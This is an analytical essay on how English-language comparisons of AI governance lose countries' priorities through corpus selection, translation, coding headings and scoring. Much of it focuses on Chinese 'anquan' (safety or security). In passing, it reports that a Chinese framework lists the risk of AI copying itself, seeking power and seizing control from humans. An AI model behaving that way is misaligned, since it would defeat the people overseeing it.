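# Whose AI Safety Priorities Are Missing from English-Language Governance Comparisons

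## How governance comparisons are made and how a priority can go missing

A governance comparison is a study, index or dataset that sets the AI laws, policies or principles of several countries or organisations side by side. Researchers make them to find out where governments agree, and officials can use them when writing rules or preparing for international talks. Most comparisons are published in English, and their makers work mainly from documents written in or translated into English. A government's or organisation's priority can be left out in the process, and the finished comparison may not show that anything is missing.

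This happened to one phrase in a Chinese emergency plan. In February 2025 the CPC Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, replaced the country's 2005 framework for public emergencies with the *国家突发事件总体应急预案* (roughly, "national overall plan for responding to emergencies"). Under its section on monitoring, local authorities are to watch weather, earthquakes, forests, traffic, infectious disease, unusual movements in finance, network data security and, at the end of a long list, AI *anquan* (安全). The word covers both "safety" and "security", as Zhao (2026) complains in *此安全非彼安全*. AI appears nowhere else in the published text.

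Someone who reads only English had little chance of noticing that the plan mentions AI. The State Council (2025) lists the plan in the English contents of its official gazette, but the title does not mention AI. Gong (2025), in *China's 4-tier emergency response system*, an explainer for the state broadcaster CGTN, describes the four types of emergency and the colour-coded alerts. The explainer does not mention AI either, which is understandable because AI is not one of the four types.

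English readers who did hear of the phrase may have seen its significance overstated. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) translate it as "artificial intelligence security", write that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. They may well be right about the authorities, but the monitoring list also includes grassland and road traffic, and the drafters' definitions of emergency types include cybersecurity and data security incidents but not AI. The concern has lasted. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), reports that AI safety has entered China's Five-Year Plan for the first time.

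AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, but even a perfect translation of the term doesn't show which harms a speaker has in mind. Counting how often the word "safety" appears would therefore make different priorities look like agreement. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out four dangers, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A Chinese standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) argues that the key risks in the Global South have less to do with system failures than with old patterns of extraction and exclusion. The Global South is a political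 grouping of the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia, which don't all share the same views. China is easier to discuss separately because it has its own developers of advanced models.

### The steps of a comparison

Whoever makes a comparison first chooses which countries or organisations, years and kinds of document to include. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers supranational bodies, and eight of its thirteen documents come from the EU. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) study jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They wanted regional spread, but they also chose jurisdictions partly by the languages their team could read. This constraint is common and they disclose it, but it may have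 excluded some countries before anyone looked for their documents.

A comparison's scope also determines how much legal force a document needs to be included. A law binds the people it addresses. A standard is a technical specification from a recognised body, which firms may adopt freely or because a regulator expects it. Voluntary principles and commitments are statements of intent. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese examples of each. The Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. A recommended standard of 2025 sets out technical criteria for the assessment, and in December 2024 seventeen companies signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. A comparison limited to laws would include the Measures but omit the standard and the commitments. Such a limit can exclude a lot of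 material, since only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law.

Researchers then search for documents. Schwab and colleagues started from OECD and UNESCO inventories, then searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, applying one set of search terms in the language of each source. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) relies mainly on the OECD's collection. Researchers next apply rules about what qualifies, and the remaining documents form the corpus, the set they read for the comparison. If the documents they found differ systematically from the ones they missed, the corpus has selection bias, and careful reading afterwards will not remove it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) warned in *Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of ethics guidelines, that a language bias may have skewed their corpus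 towards English.

Selection rules usually have good reasons. Schwab and colleagues exclude company commitments because a company has no mandate to govern, and defence instruments because states often keep those unpublished. The rule on companies leaves out one kind of "non-state actor", a term with two meanings. In the broad sense it covers any organisation or group that is not a government, from a trade union to a chip maker. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* uses it this way, and adds "non-corporate" to exclude companies. In security discussions the term often means only criminals and armed groups. Schwab and colleagues use this sense when they write of AI helping "state or non-state actors" to build chemical or nuclear weapons. A search for the term to find out what civil society wants will therefore also return a fair amount of material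 about terrorists.

The next step is to translate any documents that need it. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* uses the government's own English version first, then a professional translation from the OECD's collection, then one that the researchers commission. Researchers increasingly use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse text, for part of the work. Schwab and colleagues used AI-assisted translation for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, checked it by translating back, and took discrepancies to experts. German and Korean, at least, have plenty of text for a model to learn from. The same check is less reliable for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few datasets for training and testing models, however many people speak them.

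Coding means assigning passages of a document to categories so that researchers can count them. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) codes 835 passages from 40 sources, with 1,337 category assignments because one passage can belong to several categories. Only two of the sources are Chinese, so the paper treats its Chinese profile as indicative only. The choice of categories can also affect the results. Schwab and colleagues drew theirs from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, and they concede that this partly explains the EU's strong showing. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, uses a custom dictionary of more than 200 Chinese policy terms, so that a compound such as *quanyi* (rights and interests) counts as the equivalent of its English counterpart. Researchers need some such device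 to count terms across languages, but using it means deciding in advance whether two terms mean the same thing, which a reader might want to question.

Researchers then turn the codes into totals, shares, scores or a ranking. A total mostly measures how much text there is. Schwab and colleagues caution that theirs shows where rules are dense, not where they are strong. In the corpus behind *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026), a system that answers questions about AI rules, 45 of 68 jurisdictions have a single document each, while four North American jurisdictions supply 95 of the 242 documents. Raw counts from such a corpus would strongly reflect North American drafting habits. Finally, someone writes the summary, which is all that many readers will read.

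### One rule, lost four ways

Suppose an island state's fisheries ministry, worried about AI weather forecasts, requires any forecast sent to fishing crews to include a warning in the local language when it is uncertain. This is a safety rule, since crews can drown when forecasts are wrong.

The ministry might publish the rule as a scanned notice on a harbour authority's website. A research team starts from an international inventory, finds no entry for the island, runs a few searches in English and moves on without finding the document.

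The team may also find the notice but lose its priority in translation. The notice tells operators to admit doubt, but the translator, who has read a lot of AI policy, writes that forecasts "must be accurate". This turns a duty to warn into a duty to perform well, so a forecaster who is usually right but never admits doubt now seems to comply.

Even if the rule is translated faithfully, it can still be lost when it is categorized. Suppose the team's codebook has headings for privacy, transparency, security and sectoral innovation. A coder sees that the rule mentions fish and files it under sectoral innovation. The dataset then lists it as an example of the island promoting its industry, and no one who searches for safety will find it.

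In the last version, the priority goes missing only in the conclusion. The coder files the rule under safety, and it has its own row in the table, but the conclusion ranks countries by the duties they place on companies that build models. The island has no such companies, so it scores zero, and the summary lists it among countries that "have yet to engage" with AI safety.

How a missing priority can be found depends on which of these happened. Anyone can find the row in the table, and a second coder can move a misfiled passage. A mistranslation shows up only if the team kept the original beside the English, as Schwab and colleagues did. A document that nobody found leaves no trace in the dataset, so someone who knows the country has to point it out. This is a good reason to send each jurisdiction's results to outside experts, as they also did.

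In August 2024, ministers and senior officials from seventeen Latin American and Caribbean countries signed a declaration in Cartagena that commits them, among other things, to promoting AI in Spanish and Portuguese. The OECD's inventory entry, *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems* (2026), dates from 31 July 2026, so a researcher who relied on the inventory could have missed the declaration for almost two years. The entry is listed under UNESCO, although the OECD notes that the declaration was not a formal UNESCO summit declaration. A researcher who now looks for it under the governments that signed might still miss it.

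### Language, institutions and money

Why a priority went missing is a separate question from where it went missing. People who write about missing voices often fail to distinguish between three causes: language, Western institutional focus, and a lack of money or staff to publish.

Language is the simplest. Nobody on the team could read the harbour notice, and a decent English version would have solved the problem.

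Comparisons that focus on Western institutions can overlook texts written in English too. Researchers who look first to Brussels, Washington and the OECD also tend to take their questions from there, so a text that addresses other questions looks irrelevant to them, whatever its language. Schwab and colleagues encountered this problem when they chose their sample. Earlier writing on AI "middle powers" had used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. That definition leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which both legislate in English and where lawmakers are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

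Lack of money or staff does its damage earlier. A ministry with two overworked officials may hold firm views about AI and never publish them, and then there is nothing to find or translate. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe unequal education, digital infrastructure and access to decision-making as a cycle that keeps countries dependent and excluded, and they blame Western governments and companies as well for sidelining other priorities. ("Global Majority" overlaps with "Global South"; Anthony and colleagues keep the former for people and communities and the latter for states and institutions.)

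The usual statistics do not separate these causes. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2020 count in which 58 percent of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good came from Europe and North America. The share could be this high because the people counting missed texts in other languages, because they looked mainly where they already knew the institutions, or because organisations elsewhere had published less. The causes also reinforce each other. For example, a rule that prefers official English versions favours governments that can pay for translators.

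Anyone interpreting evidence of a gap, such as a lopsided corpus or an awkward translation, needs to distinguish between its possible causes. More translators would have helped with the harbour notice, but not with a Nigerian bill that was in English all along, or with the view that two officials never had time to write down.

Some gaps are real. South Africa's row in Schwab and colleagues' table is blank for all four areas of governance they examined. The team searched statutes, regulatory guidance and strategy documents, and had an expert check the result. They found one candidate, a draft national AI policy that the government had withdrawn in April 2026.

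## Which documents are found and how they are sorted

Several comparisons of AI governance reuse a list of ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues compiled in 2019. No database of such guidelines existed at the time, so they began with four web pages of links, where they found 27 documents. They then searched Google for six phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked up to 200 results for each, which added 28. They found another 17 by following references from one document to the next. They added the last 12, for a total of 84, by monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019.

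Documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek could qualify, but all six search phrases were in English, so a Greek guideline would probably have been found only through a link page or another document's references. American organisations issued 20 of the 84 documents and British ones issued 14. India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have one each. African and South American countries appear only through international bodies, and the list contains no Chinese issuer. This is the background to the review's warning about language bias.

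Jobin and colleagues sorted what they read under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each. Sustainability appeared in only 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. They concluded that global agreement was emerging on a few principles, but not on what these meant or how to apply them. They also suggested that sustainability and solidarity might be "flying under the radar" of mainstream debate. The two principles could also be common in documents that an English search didn't reach, and the 84 documents aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

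### Lists made from other lists

Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, responded to a skewed corpus by collecting a bigger one. They had first searched Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents for signs of interest in the Global South and found few. They then used a list of links kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, to gather 463 documents from 55 countries and several international bodies. They used software to count eleven groups of terms, such as "developing countries", "low income country" and "Africa".

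Just under a third of the documents contained none of the terms. "Global South" and closely related phrases appeared in 5.4 percent. The researchers also graded each document by the share of its vocabulary that the terms made up. No British document reached the top grade, although Britain supplied more documents than almost any other country. The researchers describe the results as strikingly similar to those from the 84.

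The two lists give the same answer, though one has five times as many documents. European institutions compiled both, and both draw heavily on the same few places. The United States, Britain and Germany account for 149 of the 463 documents, and the EU, the Council of Europe and the UN for another 124. A larger sample from much the same sources will tend to have the same tilt, and its size makes that tilt look more like a fact about the world.

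Roche and colleagues consider whether the Council of Europe's list favours English. They set the worry aside because the list covers so many countries and 15 languages, and they call the corpus representative. But the language count shows only that each of the 15 has at least one document on the list, not how many documents are missing. They analysed 457 of the 463 documents in English, using official translations where available and unofficial ones otherwise, and the other six in French or Italian.

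The study's method is also too narrow to measure the priorities of the Global South. The drafters of a Kenyan bill on loan apps, for example, have little reason to describe Kenyans as people in developing countries. The team also left out the terms "digital divide" and "global inequality", which it planned to add later. The study is therefore good evidence that documents from rich countries seldom mention poorer ones, but only weak evidence about what poorer countries want.

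*Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, is larger still, with 734 initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations. It combines eight existing lists and reviews with the institute's own searches, and reports the sources of its Global North and Global South entries separately. The OECD's collection supplied 48 percent of the Northern entries and 58 percent of the Southern ones. Jobin and colleagues' list supplied 11 percent of the Northern entries and 2 percent of the Southern ones, and an older inventory from the group AlgorithmWatch supplied 22 percent and 6 percent. Merging those two ethics lists into a new database therefore raises the North's share of entries.

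A database that reuses another list also inherits that list's rules about what to include. By the Igarapé Institute's count, governments issued 92 percent of Southern initiatives and 63 percent of Northern ones, and the institute thinks this may mean that some voices are excluded in poorer countries. But its Southern entries rely more heavily on the OECD's tracker, which leaves out companies and civil society. The institute admits this bias in an endnote but still considers the contrast clear. It may well be right that governments issue a larger share of initiatives in the South, but its figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the tracker.

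Another of its tables probably has the labels for two income groups swapped. It lists 105 initiatives for low-income countries and three for upper-middle-income countries, but China, an upper-middle-income country, has 27 by the institute's own count.

### A mostly American archive

The same OECD collection is a source for AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards that researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities built for public use. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe the archive as it stood in July 2024. Of 168 fully annotated documents, 140 were American federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The other 28 included texts from American states and cities as well as from China's central government and the European Commission, so less than 17 percent of the documents were non-American. Arnold,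 Schiff and colleagues do not count translated texts separately.

The archive has grown since. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June 2026, and the *AGORA* website now offers a collection of Chinese law and policy. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, part of a trial of automated coding, puts the archive at about 1,000 documents, most of them American, in English and from the federal level. MIT tells readers not to take the patterns as representative of the world.

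Some of this tilt comes from what the archive counts as one document. The annual American defence authorisation act is enormous and mostly unrelated to AI, so the annotators sensibly split its AI provisions into separate entries. As a result, a single American statute can produce many entries, while another country's national AI strategy may produce one.

AGORA also excludes laws that apply to AI without being about it, such as civil rights law. Arnold and colleagues argue that the list would otherwise be endless. As a result, countries that govern AI through existing labour or consumer law appear to have less AI governance than they do. Screeners also leave out documents that mention AI only in passing. They might exclude the Chinese emergency plan, which mentions AI once. The plan would certainly fail the test that the Igarapé Institute applied to the OECD's entries, which required "AI"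 or "artificial intelligence" in the title.

AGORA was meant to cover American federal law from 2020 to 2023 completely, and it did. Its makers write that they all work at American institutions and that this shaped both the first round of collecting and the categories. The results are therefore misleading when someone uses the whole file to calculate what "the world" regulates.

### European influence or shared English

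The largest of these comparisons, *Decoding Global AI Governance* (Silva, 2024), gathers 1,065 laws, bills and strategies from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union. Silva took them from the OECD's database, national databases and news alerts, and considered official documents in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The main finding is that AI rules in many parts of the world closely resemble the EU's, which Silva interprets as European influence.

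The evidence is a set of similarity scores. Software turns each document into a long list of numbers that reflects which words it uses and in what contexts. It then treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 100 percent, and arrows at right angles score zero. Compared with the EU, Singapore scores 88 percent; Canada and the African Union 87; Nigeria, Kenya and China 85; South Korea 83; Japan 82; the United States 81; and Australia 74.

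For East Asia, this could partly reflect the languages read. A Chinese rule can enter this corpus only in an English, Spanish or Portuguese version, so the software measures a translator's words. If the translator borrows a term from the EU's AI Act, the score goes up although the Chinese text hasn't changed. Governments also choose what to translate officially, and a statement of principles written for foreign readers will probably sound more European than a provincial notice. The corpus also excludes African documents that exist only in French, Arabic or Amharic. The two African countries whose scores Silva reports, Nigeria and Kenya, both legislate in English.

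Language can't explain everything, however. Singapore, Canada and Australia all publish in English, but while Singapore and Canada have some of the highest scores, Australia has the lowest score with the EU. China and South Korea score only 71 percent with each other, and they should be closer if translation made all policy documents sound alike. Silva also reports that many countries adopted provisions from the AI Act before the EU had formally passed it, which would be real influence regardless of language.

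The scores have other problems that better translation would not solve. They are symmetric, so they cannot show whether Canada borrowed from the EU or the EU from Canada. Both may have taken their wording from the OECD's principles, since Silva notes that national strategies often align with them. The scores also lack a baseline. Any two texts about AI policy share a lot of vocabulary, so it is hard to tell whether 85 percent is high without knowing what an unrelated pair would score. Silva also finds "decolonial dissent" in African policy, even though the African Union scores 87 percent. People can object to the EU's approach using the EU's own vocabulary, and a similarity score would count the objection as agreement.

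So the finding probably holds for some of the countries that write in English, but the East Asian scores are less certain. A fairly simple test would be to score the Chinese originals with software that handles both languages and compare the result with the score for the translations. Silva reports no such test and describes the three languages as a way to ensure comprehensive coverage.

Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, is more cautious. The paper compares risk management in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and it lists translation as a limitation because translated Chinese documents may lose legal or cultural nuance. The other three jurisdictions' main texts are available in official English, so nearly all of this risk falls on the Chinese part of the comparison, including the conclusion that China's centralised directives constrain public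 transparency. A reader should discount that part more than the rest, but a general caveat in a methods section doesn't make this obvious.

| Comparison | Documents | Places covered | Languages | Limits the authors name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Mostly the US, the EU and the UK | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | Possible bias towards English |
| Roche and colleagues | 463 | 55 countries and international bodies | 15 on the list, 457 documents analysed in English | Counting key terms is only a first filter |
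| Silva | 1,065 | 64 countries, the EU and the African Union | English, Spanish, Portuguese | None concerning language |
| Arnold and colleagues | 168 in July 2024 | Mostly the US | Mainly English | Gaps in regional and language coverage |
| Igarapé Institute | 734 | 78 countries and regional organisations | Not stated; sample search terms are in English | Uneven access to documents; main source omits companies and civil society |
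| Al-Maamari | No count given | EU, US, UK and China | Chinese texts in translation | Translation may lose nuance |

Most of these comparisons draw on the OECD's collection, Jobin and colleagues' list, or both. If several of them agree that AI policy comes mainly from rich countries, this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because their sources overlap.

### Two calculations with invented numbers

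A corpus drawn mostly from one language can skew a result. Suppose a team reads 100 documents, 80 in English and 20 in other languages. Half of the English documents (40) and 10 percent of the others (2) mention loss of control, so the team reports that 42 percent of AI governance documents mention it.

If the team gives the two groups equal weight, the result is the average of 50 and 10, which is 30 percent. This is lower than the 42 percent for the documents the team collected because it treats English and non-English documents as equally numerous. In general, the result is *w* × 50 + (1 − *w*) × 10, where *w* is the share of documents that are in English. If only a quarter of everything that governments and organisations have written is in English, the figure falls to 20 percent.

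Nobody knows the true *w*, so a careful team would report the two groups separately. Reweighting also makes errors in the non-English group matter more, because with equal weights each of its 20 documents counts four times as much as an English one. If the team misread one of them and the correct count is three instead of two, the equal-weight figure rises from 30 to 32.5 percent, while the plain total rises only from 42 to 43. And if the 20 documents are unusual, for instance because they were found through mentions on English websites, no weighting can correct for this.

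The second calculation estimates how many documents nobody has found. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, let them go and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose one search finds 120 documents and a second, separate search finds 60, of which 30 were already in the first set. Half of the second catch was "marked", which suggests that the first search finds about half of all documents. If 120 is half, there are 240 in all:

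120 × 60 ÷ 30 = 240

The two searches together found 150 different documents (120 + 60 − 30), so about 90 remain unseen.

The method assumes that finding a document in one search makes it no more likely to appear in the other. AI policy searches usually break this assumption, because both are more likely to find famous documents. Suppose there are 450 documents, 50 famous and 400 obscure. The first search finds 40 of the famous ones and 80 of the obscure ones, and the second finds 30 of each. By chance alone, the searches would share 24 famous documents (40 × 30 ÷ 50) and 6 obscure ones (80 × 30 ÷ 400). The totals are again 120, 60 and 30, so the formula again gives 240 documents instead of 450, and 90 unseen documents instead of 300.

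Searching in different places causes the opposite error. If one team searches in English and another in Spanish, they will find few of the same documents, and the formula will give too high a total. When both searches start from the same sort of list, as they mostly do, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. Even then, it covers only documents that at least one of the searches could have found. The 240 do not include, for example, a scanned notice on a harbour authority's website in a language that neither team searches.

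A team has to record the overlap between its searches to estimate how many documents it has missed. Many teams delete duplicates without recording them, which removes the only internal evidence for that estimate.

### What a heading can hide

Reviewers also have to sort the documents in the corpus under headings. Jobin and colleagues put safety under non-maleficence, together with security and harm. They put concerns about jobs mainly under solidarity, which only six documents mention, although public bodies also raised them under justice. Six is therefore too low a count of the documents concerned about employment, and a reader who looked for job losses under harm would find very little.

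The Igarapé Institute sorts initiatives under five headings adapted from the OECD's principles. "Safety, Security, and Robustness" (391 initiatives) covers reliable and secure algorithms, data privacy and protection against misuse. Changes in the labour market belong under "Inclusive and Sustainable Development" (234), and a request for more computing power would most naturally go under "AI Innovation Ecosystem" (364). Data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data about its people and institutions, has no obvious place. One coder might treat it as privacy, which falls under the safety heading, while another might treat it as innovation policy.

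An initiative can be filed under several headings at once, which makes sorting errors less serious. But a labour ministry that worries most about mass unemployment and never mentions secure algorithms would add one to the count for "development" and none to the count for "safety", much as the fisheries ministry's warning rule was filed under innovation.

Separate chapters can have the same effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on sovereignty over infrastructure, data and models in its policy chapter, but covers safety in its chapter on responsible AI, which Stanford HAI defines as practices that keep AI systems safe, fair and beneficial. This arrangement is reasonable, and the sovereignty section gives these concerns proper attention. Still, a reader who wants to know which countries care about safety will probably turn to the responsible AI chapter and may miss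 the sovereignty section.

*AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, shows how badly headings can mislead in both directions. AGORA holds it in English. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from those that arise from its use. The inherent safety risks include software flaws and the danger that other countries will cut off chips, software and tools through export restrictions. The risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans comes much later, as the last item under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and family.

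A coder who sorts by heading would therefore record access to chips as a safety concern and loss of control as an ethical one, the reverse of what many English-speaking readers would expect. Searching the English text for "loss of control" would be no more reliable. It would find a passage about systems that break down after misuse or an attack, but miss the passage about AI seizing control, which uses the word "uncontrollable" instead.

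Filing jobs or chips under development rather than safety may not be a mistake, because the word "safety" stops being useful if it covers every national concern. Losing a livelihood to an AI system seems to qualify as a safety issue, since AI causes the harm. A chip shortage is harder to fit in, because the harm comes from not having AI. TC260's reasoning appears to be that an industry dependent on imported parts can have its supply disrupted, which makes chip supply more like a question of secure infrastructure. A comparison can leave chip supply out of its safety category, but it should then report that China gives it a prominent place among its safety risks and that the comparison counts it elsewhere, so that readers can disagree.

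Careful coding doesn't remove the problem. To check their 77 categories, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of people code the same 21 documents. Agreement averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.43 for the least reliable category. These figures measure how consistently people apply the same codebook, so two coders can agree perfectly that jobs belong under development if the codebook puts them there. AGORA took its risk categories from a framework by the American standards institute NIST, and its makers acknowledge that people from other backgrounds might have chosen different themes.

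The choice of categories also affects percentages. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) compares texts from the EU, the United States, China and the engineering association IEEE, and finds that binding legislation makes up 37.9 percent of regulatory approaches in the Chinese texts. If two of the other approaches were merged, binding legislation might no longer be the largest. A subject left off the list gets a share of zero, however many pages a government has devoted to it. In a more extreme case, one benchmark measures "Safety" by training compute and model size.

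India can appear to have barely started on AI policy or to be a regional leader, depending on which types of document are counted. According to ThePrint (2026), the AI Index counts a single Indian law on AI between 2016 and 2025. The Igarapé Institute lists 25 Indian initiatives, more than for any other country in South Asia. Both counts can be right, because most AI policy everywhere takes the form of programmes, strategies and recommendations rather than laws.

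### What the remedies change

Searching country by country helps find Southern initiatives, though the measured gain is modest. Igarapé Institute supplemented existing lists by searching Google for each country's name with phrases such as "AI policy". These searches supplied 19 percent of its Southern entries (about 35 of 183) and 11 percent of its Northern ones (about 57 of 516). Without them, the South's share of the two groups would have been roughly 24 percent instead of 26. The true effect may be even smaller, since some of these initiatives could also have come from another list.

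We can learn little from that result about searching in local languages, because the sample phrases are in English. A direct test would be to run the same search in English and in the country's official languages, then report what only the second search found. None of the comparisons in the table reports such a test. A Cambridge study of 327 regional documents illustrates that there is more regional material than one would expect from an international inventory.

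Hiring people who know the country changes coverage much more. For the Global Index on Responsible AI, run from South Africa, researchers around the world gather evidence on their countries or regions using a common set of questions. According to IDRC, the Canadian development agency that helped fund it, the first edition in 2024 drew on 160 researchers and covered 138 countries and jurisdictions. For the second, the Global Center on AI Governance recruited more than 150 researchers, who collected and checked over 100,000 pieces of data. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* puts the second edition's coverage at 135 countries, far more than the 55 to 78 in the document collections above.

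Local knowledge also seems to affect what a comparison includes. Igarapé Institute's database has three initiatives for Nigeria, which makes the country look almost inactive. In the second Global Index, Nigeria ranks 38th, and Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) reports that the country earned recognition for its work on AI literacy and children's rights. Part of the difference is timing, since Nigeria's 2025 strategy came too late for Igarapé's data. But a comparison that counts laws can also easily miss work that teaches people to recognise what AI can get wrong or protects children from it.

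Researchers in each country supply the index's evidence, but its benchmarks are the same everywhere and, as IDRC describes them, based on human rights. The first edition's main conclusions, listed in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024), include weak protection of human rights and persistent gaps in gender equality. These findings are important, but they are also the kind that such benchmarks are designed to produce, and a government whose first worry is electricity for data centres may get little credit for it. The same concern applies to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which ranks 80 countries by how well they live up to democratic values. With more than 1,000 contributors from over 120 countries, it will miss fewer documents, but it still uses a single scale to judge which ones matter.

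A clean test of how local researchers affect coverage would assign the same questions about the same country to two teams, one based there and one abroad. The difference in coverage between the Global Index and the document collections doesn't isolate that effect, because the index also had a different purpose and far more staff.

The easiest remedy is to state which languages the corpus contains and how many documents are in each. This adds no documents, but it would let a reader do the first of the two calculations above and see how far the result depends on English. Jobin and colleagues named their five languages and stated their doubts in 2019. When Igarapé Institute took over their list six years later, it noted in its description of the source that the list left out legal and academic texts, but didn't mention the languages. If the data had included a column giving each document's language,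 the warning would have been passed on with the list.

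## What changes when Chinese policy texts are put into English

A column giving each document's language would show readers which texts in a corpus are translations, but not what the translators decided. Translators of Chinese documents on AI repeatedly have to decide whether to translate *anquan* (安全) as "safety", "security", both, or one or the other depending on context.

Many English-speaking AI specialists use "safety" and "security" for different problems. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer from a newsletter on Chinese technology, defines AI safety as ensuring that systems behave as intended and cause no unintended harm, and AI security as protecting them from outside threats or misuse. A Chinese drafter who writes *anquan* hasn't made this distinction, but the English translation will make it look as if the drafter had.

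### One title in two English versions

In April 2025 China's standards authorities issued GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard for assessing generative AI services. Its drafters gave it an English title, but *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a full translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has a different one.

| Version | Title | What a reader would probably expect |
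|---|---|---|
| Chinese original | 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | Basic *anquan* requirements, in either sense or both |
| Drafters' English | Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service | Rules against hackers, leaks and sabotage |
| CSET's English | Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services | Rules to stop AI from harming people by accident |

Both English titles are partly misleading. The standard requires companies to audit their code and check for hidden backdoors, which fits "security". But much of it covers training data and model output, and its list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power. CSET explains in a footnote that it mostly chose "safety" because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. "Safety" is a reasonable term for preventing a chatbot from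 producing forbidden text unintentionally, but few readers would expect "safety requirements" to include a rule about harming the national image.

CSET translates *anquan* as "safety" in some places and "security" in others. A clause on preventing data leaks becomes "Model Environment Security", and software has "security vulnerabilities". The full title contains *anquan* twice, because the Chinese for "cybersecurity" includes it. CSET translated the draft of one of the standard's companion documents as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but its 2026 translation refers to that document as "Security Specifications". Switching by context makes for better English, but a search for "safety" misses some uses of *anquan*, and readers can't tell whether the drafters or the translator changed the word.

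Databases then copy the translator's choice. AGORA holds CSET's translation of an earlier version of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Digital Policy Alert, another policy database, lists the later standard as *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and labels it "Cybersecurity regulation". Someone who searches titles for "safety" would find only the earlier version. A reader who used only AGORA might conclude that China regulates AI safety, while one who used only Digital Policy Alert might conclude that China treats AI as a cybersecurity problem.

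The wording also differs in the body of the text. CSET's translation of the 2024 version lists "corpus safety", "model safety" and "safety measures", while SESEC, an EU-backed office that monitors Chinese standards, has "training data security", "model security" and "security measures". A program that counts words such as "safety" would score the two English versions very differently.

But a better title wouldn't always change the category. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* has the same "Cybersecurity regulation" label, although its title contains "Safety". The coders may have based the label on the committee's name or on the content.

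The committee, TC260, hasn't settled on one word either. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes both Chinese and English texts, and the English headings use "safety" throughout. The Chinese principles open with a call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" *anquan*, a slogan that Chinese diplomats normally translate with "security". Because Chinese uses the same word for both, the connection between AI risks and national security doctrine is plain in Chinese but hard to keep in English. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a news item about the previous edition, uses "security" in the framework's title. The words "ChatGPT said" still appear at the top of the item, so the wording may have come from a language model.

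### How often official translations differ

The Chinese government publishes official English versions of most of its foreign policy statements, so differences between the Chinese and English texts can be counted. Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?* summarizes her 2022 article in the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis*. She compared passages from 91 speeches and policy documents issued between 2013 and 2019 with their official English versions, selecting passages about the government's view of the world, its goals and how it means to reach them.

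Mokry sorted the differences into three classes. Minor differences don't change the meaning, as when "international situation" becomes "world". Differences of degree make the same point more or less strongly. For example, China will "push forward the establishment of" a community of shared future in Chinese, but "build" one in English. Substantive differences change the meaning. A 2019 policy paper puts the United Nations at the core of the "current" global governance system, but the English version leaves out "current", a word that bears on whether Beijing expects the system to last.

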